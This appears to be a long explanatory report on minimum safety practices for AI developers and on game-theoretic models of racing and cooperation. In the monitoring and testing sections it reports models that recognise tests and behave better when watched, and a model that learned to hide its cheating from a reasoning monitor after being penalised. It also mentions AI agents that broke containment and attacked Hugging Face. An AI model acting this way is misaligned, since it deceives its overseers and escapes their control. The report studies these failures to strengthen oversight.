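Even if developers cannot prove that an AGI will be friendly, they can agree on minimum practices, which are individual safety measures that every party to a shared protocol must follow. Specialists have proposed dozens of these and largely agree they are sensible, but know much less about how much any of them would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

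### Early proposals and the 2023 survey

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards for AGI research. Experts would examine projects in advance, much as ethics boards examine medical experiments on people, and projects that might produce an uncontrolled AGI would lose funding or face a partial or total ban. The proposal suited a field in which researchers applied for grants. A company that pays for its own research doesn't have to submit its plans to anyone, so a board could stop it only if the company consented or the law gave the board that power.

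*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveys a wider range of proposals and divides them into measures society could take, such as regulating research, outside constraints on an AGI, such as confinement, and designs that would make an AGI safe in itself. Friendly AI belongs to the third group. Minimum practices are mostly rules for researchers and outside constraints. Such constraints may hold a weak system but are much less dependable against one that is smarter than the people controlling it.

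By 2023 AI companies had adopted some of these measures and promised others. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists what every AGI developer should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere, and 51 replied. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and on average 85% of respondents agreed with each practice. The extremes were:

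| Practice | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Let outsiders audit models | 1.8 |
| Let other companies scrutinise models | 0.7 |
| Avoid sudden jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Notify other companies | 0.4 |

A company can carry out the three most popular practices on its own. Support was weakest for slowing the growth of capabilities and for dealing with rivals, which are what a shared protocol would add to a company's own policy. Many respondents were undecided rather than opposed. When asked about notifying other companies, 29% neither agreed nor disagreed and another 16% didn't know.

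Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise and availability, so the sample is not representative. Company employees were the most favourable, with an average of 1.54 compared with 1.16 for academics, perhaps because many of the statements described practices their companies already followed or planned to adopt. The researchers also asked only whether developers should adopt each practice, not what it would cost or how much risk it would remove, so respondents could easily approve of all fifty without weighing the cost.

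### Testing before internal and public use

A testing rule requires developers to check a model for dangerous abilities and signs of misbehaviour before anyone relies on it. This addresses the risk that a company deploys a system without knowing what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test that measures whether a model helps novices carry out a biological attack. Novices work through a simulation of key steps in an attack, some with a model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

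Testing takes staff, computing power and time. It costs a company revenue if it delays public release and slows the company's research if it delays internal use, which may matter more in a race. But rules that apply only from public release would miss the most capable models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that in November Anthropic was using an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on an internal capability index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, only two points above the previous best, Opus 5.5.

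Testing gives stronger evidence that a model can carry out a dangerous task than that it can't, because a model that doesn't do the task may have been badly prompted or may have recognised the test and behaved well. Fable 5.2 showed more awareness of being tested than three other recent Claude models. METR also finds that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Testing reduces catastrophic risk only if a bad result changes what the developer does, and nobody has estimated how much risk it removes.

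### What should trigger a stop

A trigger is a finding, agreed in advance, that requires a developer to stop or add safeguards. Several companies have published frameworks that name capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. Naming them in advance matters because a company whose valuable new model has just failed a test has a strong incentive to decide that the test was too strict.

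Training computation is the simplest trigger, since a developer knows the figure before training starts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to identify frontier models. But Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Better algorithms have lately improved capabilities more than larger training runs have. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 operations.

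Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, expects this to catch more of Anthropic's own models than of most rivals', according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so the request is hard to dismiss as self-serving. The lower threshold would still be a temporary fix. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold ten times lower stays up to date for about two years. If it falls 60-fold, the higher of the two estimates from MIRI's researchers, it lasts about seven months. Training computation can still be an easy way to decide who has to run tests, but a poor guide to when a developer should stop.

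A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

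An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached a pretraining loss of 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in less than three months, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

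Loss also misses whatever a model learns afterwards. In the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, a developer rewards the model for completing tasks. Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models show how large the effect can be:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

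A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have detected almost none of the progress in that time.

Developers could also cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinitely bad, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan adds that customers don't pay for low loss, so a company can make the figure look worse without losing sales. To look worse on capability tests,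 it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He offers what he calls preliminary evidence: misalignment scores for four recent Claude models fall from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). But the largest, Fable 5.2, was also the best at recognising tests, so its score may be lower partly because it behaves better when it is being observed.

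Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss as a first standard that developers could improve. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how much of the company's research is done by AI. If crossing any one of several limits required a developer to stop, the developer would have to game all of them to avoid stopping, but it would also face more false alarms.

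### Pausing together after a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the scheme by Alaga and Schuett whose legal risks Felstead examined, sets out how a trigger at one company could bind the others:

1. Developers, or outside auditors, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses specified work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause related work of their own.
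4. Developers analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose company A finds that its new model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. A stops training and using the model and notifies companies B and C. B pauses training of a similar model that is halfway done, while C has no comparable model and continues its work. Once A has a working safeguard, B tests it too, and both companies resume when their models meet the threshold.

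A bad test result therefore sets A back less than if A paused alone, because B cannot use the pause to overtake it. But every developer still has a reason to avoid thorough testing, since a weak test is less likely to trigger a pause. The parties would have to agree on the tests and how thoroughly to run them, as well as on the pause.

False alarms could become expensive because each one could stop work at several companies. If five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a danger, there is a 33% chance of at least one false alarm that year. The companies might tolerate a false alarm if they could resolve it in two weeks, but they would be tempted to leave the protocol if it took six months.

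Alaga and Schuett allow developers to continue after adding safeguards. Yudkowsky objected to that practice, saying that a failed test should lead a project to abandon its approach. A protocol could partly meet his objection by requiring the repaired model to pass tests its developer had never seen. Otherwise a developer might train the model to pass the old test and leave the underlying fault in place. Nobody has estimated how much risk coordinated pausing would remove, and nobody could make a useful estimate before the tests and the conditions for resuming were settled.

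### Containment, monitoring and a model's written reasoning

Developers limit what a system can reach on the assumption that testing will sometimes fail. They give it only the network access, accounts and permissions that its task requires, and people or other AI systems watch what it does and can stop it. If a system with bad aims passes its tests, it should then be able to do less harm.

Containment makes an assistant less useful, because one that has to ask permission for everything is slow and one without internet access can't do many jobs. Containment can also fail without anyone noticing, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack. A minimum protocol would therefore have to require developers to attack their own containment regularly, since OpenAI would have complied on paper with a rule that only required isolation.

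Monitoring works better if a model's plans are visible. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of cheating. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows how a developer can accidentally undermine this monitoring, using a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for cheating had also applied to the model's written reasoning.

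The model learned to mention its cheating less often. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less common, which would have made the model seem much more honest to anyone who judged it by its words. But signs of cheating in its actual solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of all cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

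In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model discussed cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although the evidence comes from one company and a small run.

A rule against penalising a model's written reasoning would suit a shared protocol well. It requires little of developers, although they give up an easy way to make their models look better behaved. Without the rule, each company might have to make the mistake itself to learn about it, and might not notice when it did. Google's figures measure how the penalty damaged monitoring, but they don't show how much avoiding it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

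The rule may become less useful as models improve. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to keep getting worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already very good at this at release, but nobody knew because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Protecting weights, sharing incidents and withholding methods

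Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's monitors or limits, so every other safeguard depends partly on security. A minimum protocol would restrict who can copy the weights and require defences against criminals, foreign states and the developer's own staff. It might also have to protect the weights from the model itself. The burden would fall largely on researchers, who would lose easy access to the models they study. Anthropic gave some indication of how much time this work can take in November, when it delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on weight security and alignment. Nobody has estimated how much such work reduces the chance of theft, let alone catastrophe.

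Incident sharing is meant to keep one company from repeating another's mistake. A developer would have to report break-ins, escapes and near misses in enough detail for others to check their own systems for the same fault. None of the respondents to the 2023 survey opposed sharing security information across the industry, although they were lukewarm about notifying other companies. A frank report may embarrass a company, expose it to lawsuits or reveal a trade secret. Careful companies could also look worse than careless ones because they find more incidents, so a protocol should penalize companies for hiding incidents, not for reporting many.

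Restraint in publishing is meant to keep dangerous methods from people who would misuse them, including developers outside the protocol. In the survey, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should review research internally before publishing it. The review takes time, and withholding a paper prevents outsiders from finding its errors or building on it. Even a successful rule would only delay the spread of a method, because other researchers may discover it themselves and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

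The hard cases are findings that help both safety and capabilities. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave its competitors a clearer view of its progress, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from computing power set aside for safety, so that they would gain little by using it to improve capabilities instead. A protocol could therefore require developers to be open about safety work but limit what they share about methods that mainly make AI more powerful. Google's result clearly belongs among the findings to publish.

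### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

Recursive self-improvement could become too fast for people to check each model before it helps make the next one. A waiting period would keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time. It would also delay when a model with bad aims could sabotage research or pass those aims to its successor.

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei has proposed a cooling-off period of only days. Suppose a company takes three months to build a model, and each model speeds up work on the next. Without a wait, improvements can feed back into research about four times a year. A ten-day wait reduces this to about 3.6 times, and a nine-month wait to once. The short wait gives testers a chance to find problems, but only the long one slows the company much.

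In return, researchers would have to use old tools while better ones sat idle. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused abilities build up during such a delay, so a company that broke a nine-month rule could switch at once to much better models. The incentive to cheat is greatest when progress is fast, which is also when the delay is most valuable. No one has estimated how much either version would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

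### What a cap on research computing might achieve

Larsen and Dean estimate how much delay their proposal would cause, rather than how much risk it would remove. From January 2027, each company would use at most 15% of its computing power to improve capabilities, compared with about 66% in their example of an unrestricted company. They "roughly estimate" that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement, by a year.

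Any such estimate has to assume how strongly research depends on computing power. A simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes progress in software proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If labour stays the same and computing falls from 66% to 15% of the total, the rate of progress falls to (15/66)^0.45, or about 51% of what it was. A year's progress then takes nearly two years, so the cap delays the explosion by about a year if it would otherwise have been about a year away.

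But AI systems increasingly supply the labour, and they run on the same chips. If AI did all the research and its labour fell in the same proportion as computing, progress would fall to about 23% of its former rate. The cap would then delay the explosion by a year even if the explosion had been less than four months away. These calculations are not Larsen and Dean's, but they show that the delay depends heavily on how far AI has already replaced human researchers.

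A cap on the share of computing power used for research also weakens as the total grows. A company that doubled its total every year would have as much computing power for research after about two years as it had before the cap, though still far less than it would have had without one. Better algorithms would let it do more with the same computing power. The estimate also assumes that every leading company complies, which is why Larsen and Dean want independently verified disclosures.

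It is also unclear which work the cap covers. For example, an experiment to make a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research escape the cap. That makes the cap harder to evade, but it could restrict useful safety work.

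Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail, and that a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. How much the delay would reduce risk depends on how much a year of preparation helps. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland expects that many more years would be needed.

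### Setting a limit on the danger itself

Ideally, the AI Futures Project would have the government limit risk directly. Outside assessors would judge how dangerous each company's work was, and the government might require, for example, that the work carry less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Each company could then choose the safeguards that reduced its risk most cheaply.

A 1% risk of catastrophe each month comes to about 11% over a year. If five companies each ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe within the year would be about 45%. The 1% figure only illustrates how a rule might read, but the calculation shows that a protocol would have to limit the total risk from all developers over the whole period. Assessors would also need to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, which they have no way to do. The AI Futures Project itself acknowledges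 that such judgements are subjective.

Several imperfect practices might achieve a lot together. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance each of passing its tests, getting past containment and going unnoticed by monitors. If the failures are independent, it defeats all three safeguards 2.7% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that one shared flaw defeats all three, for example because the model can detect when it is being watched, the figure rises to about 12%. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for a system capable of causing a global catastrophe. A fourth safeguard that depended on the model's honesty would do little about the shared flaw. A waiting period would do more, because the extra time doesn't depend on what the model reveals.

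## Whether competing developers would keep an agreement

A developer that observes an agreed waiting period loses ground to any rival that secretly ignores it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because each side would be tempted to race ahead and fear that the other was about to. Ikaxas, a pseudonymous philosophy teacher, quotes and disputes this view in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), which uses a small model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

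### Two games with the same stakes

Two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner gains as much as the other developer loses, unless the winner fails to control its AI. In that case, both suffer the same disaster. If neither builds, both get 0.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −90. If the chance of disaster is 5%, a developer that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. With A's payoff first in each cell, the full table is:

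| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get −4.5 each, when each would have got 0 if both had held back.

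If the chance of disaster is 20% and nothing else changes, the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. A now does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its choice alone. Both developers prefer the one in which they hold back.

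The first game turns into the second when a lone racer's expected loss from disaster exceeds its expected gain from winning. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the disaster, this happens when the chance of disaster is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% here. Ikaxas thinks a disaster could plausibly be 99 times as bad as winning is good, in which case any chance above 1% is enough. The game can therefore change even if developers think disaster is unlikely, but they must believe that it would be far worse than winning would be good, and that it would harm them whoever caused it.

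The penalty for losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how sure a developer must be that the rival will hold back. In the second table, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to hold back too. If the penalty were 50 instead of 10, A would need to be 71% sure. The fear of falling permanently behind can therefore make mutual restraint much harder to reach, though it doesn't turn the assurance game back into a dilemma.

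*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker. It argues that players will race however large the catastrophe is, because winner and loser suffer it equally and it cancels out of their calculations. The right-hand column of either table shows how this can happen. If B is racing anyway, a worse disaster lowers A's payoff by the same amount whether or not A races. In the left-hand column, where B holds back, the disaster doesn't cancel out, because it doesn't happen if A holds back too. At least in this simple model, then, the bleak result applies to a developer that already expects its rival to race.

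The value of winning is also disputed. A commenter on the post pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly might let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who considered winning as good as a disaster is bad would face a prisoner's dilemma whenever the chance of disaster was below 50%. But Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If A's racing is certain to make B race, then even in the first table A is choosing between 0 for holding back and −4.5 for racing, and should hold back.

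### How much safety a leader can afford

Developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so taking more care slows a team down. The AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

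A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The most safety it can afford follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower accepts second place, the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*).
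2. To win instead, the follower has to reduce its own safety below *s* − Δ, so it gets slightly less than *s* − Δ.
3. Overtaking therefore pays when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.
4. The leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller, without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the follower gets 0.2 by staying behind and just under 0.2 by overtaking. At a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind but almost 0.4 by overtaking. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose full safety.

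Halving the enmity raises the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead, at least until the leader reaches full safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. An agreement to share the benefits of AGI should have a similar effect, because a developer would then lose less if a rival won.

They also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. For an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

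| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean a smaller gap between first and second, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

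Surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can lead a team in this model to cut safety more. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little on average from a slight cut, but a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut a great deal. This is weak evidence against embedded evaluators and shared test results, because the teams learn only how capable their rivals are, not whether they are keeping a promise. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to what the others do, and being able to respond is the main reason to want transparency in an agreement.

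### Five factors that help

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked more generally what would make companies cooperate on safety. All three were then at OpenAI. If *p* is the chance that the other company cooperates, a company should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The letters *a* to *d* stand for the company's payoffs, and each of the five factors changes one term:

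| Factor | Cooperation is easier when | Term |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A company expects others to cooperate | *p* is higher |
| Shared upside | It gains more if everyone cooperates | *a* is higher |
| Low exposure | It loses less if it cooperates and others don't | *b* is higher |
| Low advantage | It gains less by exploiting others' cooperation | *c* is lower |
| Shared downside | It loses more if nobody cooperates | *d* is lower |

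Limiting what a developer loses by holding back while its rival races can greatly reduce the trust required. In the assurance game above, that developer gets −26. If the agreement improved this to −20, perhaps by letting developers resume work as soon as anyone broke the rules, the trust required would fall from 44% to 17%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 6 for racing alone would be enough, because it would cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to −1.

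In other industries, the law and customers already penalize companies that skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues think these penalties are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't compete that way. They doubt that the same pressures are strong enough in AI, because customers can't judge how safe a system is and much of the harm would fall on other people.

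Askell and colleagues also point out that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may defect unintentionally, and that rivals may disagree about whether anyone has broken the agreement. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, but a rival could reasonably have treated the attack as a breach of a containment rule. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness is useful because one mistake can otherwise lead to escalating distrust. Too much forgiveness would let a developer describe every breach as an accident.

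### When firms can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop their capabilities at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle.

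Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and a rival's racing lowers them by 10%. Safety research advances at half of full speed, firms discount future profits by 30% a year, and the risk beyond the limit is constant. The model then gives three ranges:

| Annual risk beyond the safe limit | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both firms race |
| 5% to 10% | Both race, or both keep pace with safety research |
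| Above 10% | Both keep pace with safety research |

If both firms keep pace with safety research, each gives up half of its 10% net growth, or 5% a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half of 20%, or 10% a year. If the risk is between 5% and 10% a year, slowing down is worthwhile only if both firms do it. Firms could keep an agreement in this range without a court to enforce it, because each could threaten to race forever if the other broke it. The threat is credible because, once both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone.

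The percentages are illustrative, but they show how demanding the conditions are for firms that care only about profit. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread over ten years is about 1% a year, which would leave racing as the only stable outcome. In the earlier model, the same 10% would be just enough for cooperation if a disaster were nine times as bad as winning is good. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits firms would lose in a disaster, and note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. Whether developers would keep an agreement therefore depends partly on whether their leaders care about anything besides profit.

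When one firm is ahead, an agreement requires it to slow down and let the other catch up. It may be willing to do so while capabilities are near the safe limit. If they are already far beyond it, the leader prefers to keep racing because waiting for safety research would mean giving up too much growth. If developers put off an agreement until the danger is obvious, the leader may no longer have a reason to join.

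Firms can also hide what they have built. A firm that races in secret gains a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. In the example above, with a 7% annual risk, firms would still keep the agreement if rivals discovered a breach within about two years. At 5.5%, they would keep it only if rivals discovered the breach within about five months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting an embedded evaluator report on unreleased models.

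### Doubts about a rival's intentions

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so", and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why firms that would pause if their competitors did might still fail to stop. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the risk of disaster disappears once both firms have stopped.

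If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, they may race for ever, and disaster is then certain. A firm may also suspect that its rival is of a kind that would never stop. The result then depends on how much the firms trust each other:

- With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
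- With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster.
- With high trust, two rational firms will very probably stop.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always make firms more likely to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger is so great that stopping can be worthwhile even if there is only an 8% chance that the rival is rational. If a firm takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped, both can agree to stop on the same date. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that it prefers to let the other stop first, and neither stops. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow.

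This is a reason to avoid monitoring that is only moderately good, but the model's assumption that every stop is permanent makes the problem look worse than it is. A real developer that paused and saw its rival continue could resume work, so it would risk much less by pausing first.

### When safer AI encourages racing

Better safety research can make an agreement harder to keep. If it reduced the chance of disaster in Ikaxas's model from 20% to 5%, the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers that had been holding back, at no risk, would each have a reason to race, and if both did, they would face a 5% risk and be worse off than before the research. If they had already been racing, the same research would have improved their payoffs from −18 to −4.5, so the danger of starting a race is not enough reason to withhold it.

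*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats speed and safety as competing uses of a limited budget. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. A government that gives firms money for safety work should therefore make sure they can't spend it on speed.

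In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research that makes racing less deadly weakens the reason to cooperate, but research that advances the safe limit faster strengthens it, because firms that respect the limit then give up less growth. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed instead of 50%, the thresholds in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%. But if the risk rises steadily as capabilities move beyond the limit, racing can remain a stable outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

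### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that every developer knows the risk. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and B at 5%, with the same stakes as before. B will race whatever A does, and A will race too if it knows this. A single developer that thinks the risk is low can therefore undo an agreement that everyone else would have kept. Ikaxas notes that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". If developers disagree this much, joint testing that brings their estimates closer may do more to sustain an agreement than further promises.

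The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and that the AI race may never end. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low and even a developer with a narrow lead has room to take precautions. But each additional AGI also adds a chance of disaster. Ikaxas's model includes only the risk from the winner's AI. If a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, then above some level of risk each developer would prefer to hold back even if its rival raced.

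People may also not behave as the theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race for at least five rounds. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the winner's risk of a setback. People's choices varied more than those of frontier language models, which tended towards extreme policies. A developer therefore can't be sure that its rival will follow the equilibrium strategy, and it should be wary of asking its own AI what to do.

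### Repeated dealings, few players and mobile staff

Cooperation is hardest when the parties meet only once. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts its model of the United States and China with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. AI companies, by contrast, release new models several times a year, so they can punish a breach in the next round.

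Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above describes one generation of models instead of the whole race. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 5 once, then gets −4.5 instead of 0 in every later generation because its rival stops cooperating. Breaking the agreement is a mistake if, after each generation, the chance of another is at least 53%. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues), a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, recommends starting with low-stakes issues so that developers have a precedent when more is at stake.

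Recursive self-improvement threatens agreements that rely on punishing breaches later, because one breach could put a developer too far ahead to be punished. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game. Developers may therefore keep their promises for years and break them when they matter most. A good record on small matters is weak evidence that a developer would comply then, so an agreement would need to change the incentives beforehand, for instance by limiting how large a lead a single breach could give.

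In most of the models, cooperation is easier when there are only a few large developers. Each has more to lose from a shared disaster, and its own restraint removes a larger part of the total risk. A serious accident could also bring public anger and new laws down on all of them, much as an accident at one nuclear plant can threaten every operator. Armstrong and colleagues favour encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help under some conditions. But consolidation also puts more power in fewer hands and raises the risk of a cartel.

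In the models, each company is also a single decision-maker, usually one that cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues regard that as a deliberate worst case, since employees have often shown that they care about what they build. A company has more to lose by breaking a promise if its staff would resign over it, particularly when a few hundred people have skills that every rival wants. Employees may also know about a breach long before an outsider could detect it.

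Resignations also have drawbacks. Several safety researchers left leading companies in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety, and their departure left fewer people inside to object. Staff who move to a rival take methods with them, which narrows the leader's advantage. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose advantage falls from 0.2 to 0.1 can maintain only half as much safety, unless the two companies also become less hostile.

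## Checking compliance and dealing with developers who stay outside

Rivals can punish a broken promise only if they find out about it, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model they sometimes have to do so within months. Most breaches would happen inside a developer's offices and data centres, where its rivals can't look, so the parties to a shared protocol need inspectors who can. They also need a way to deal with developers that have not joined. Inspectors have no access to those developers' work, and members will hesitate to slow down if an outsider is about to overtake them.

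### Evaluators inside the company

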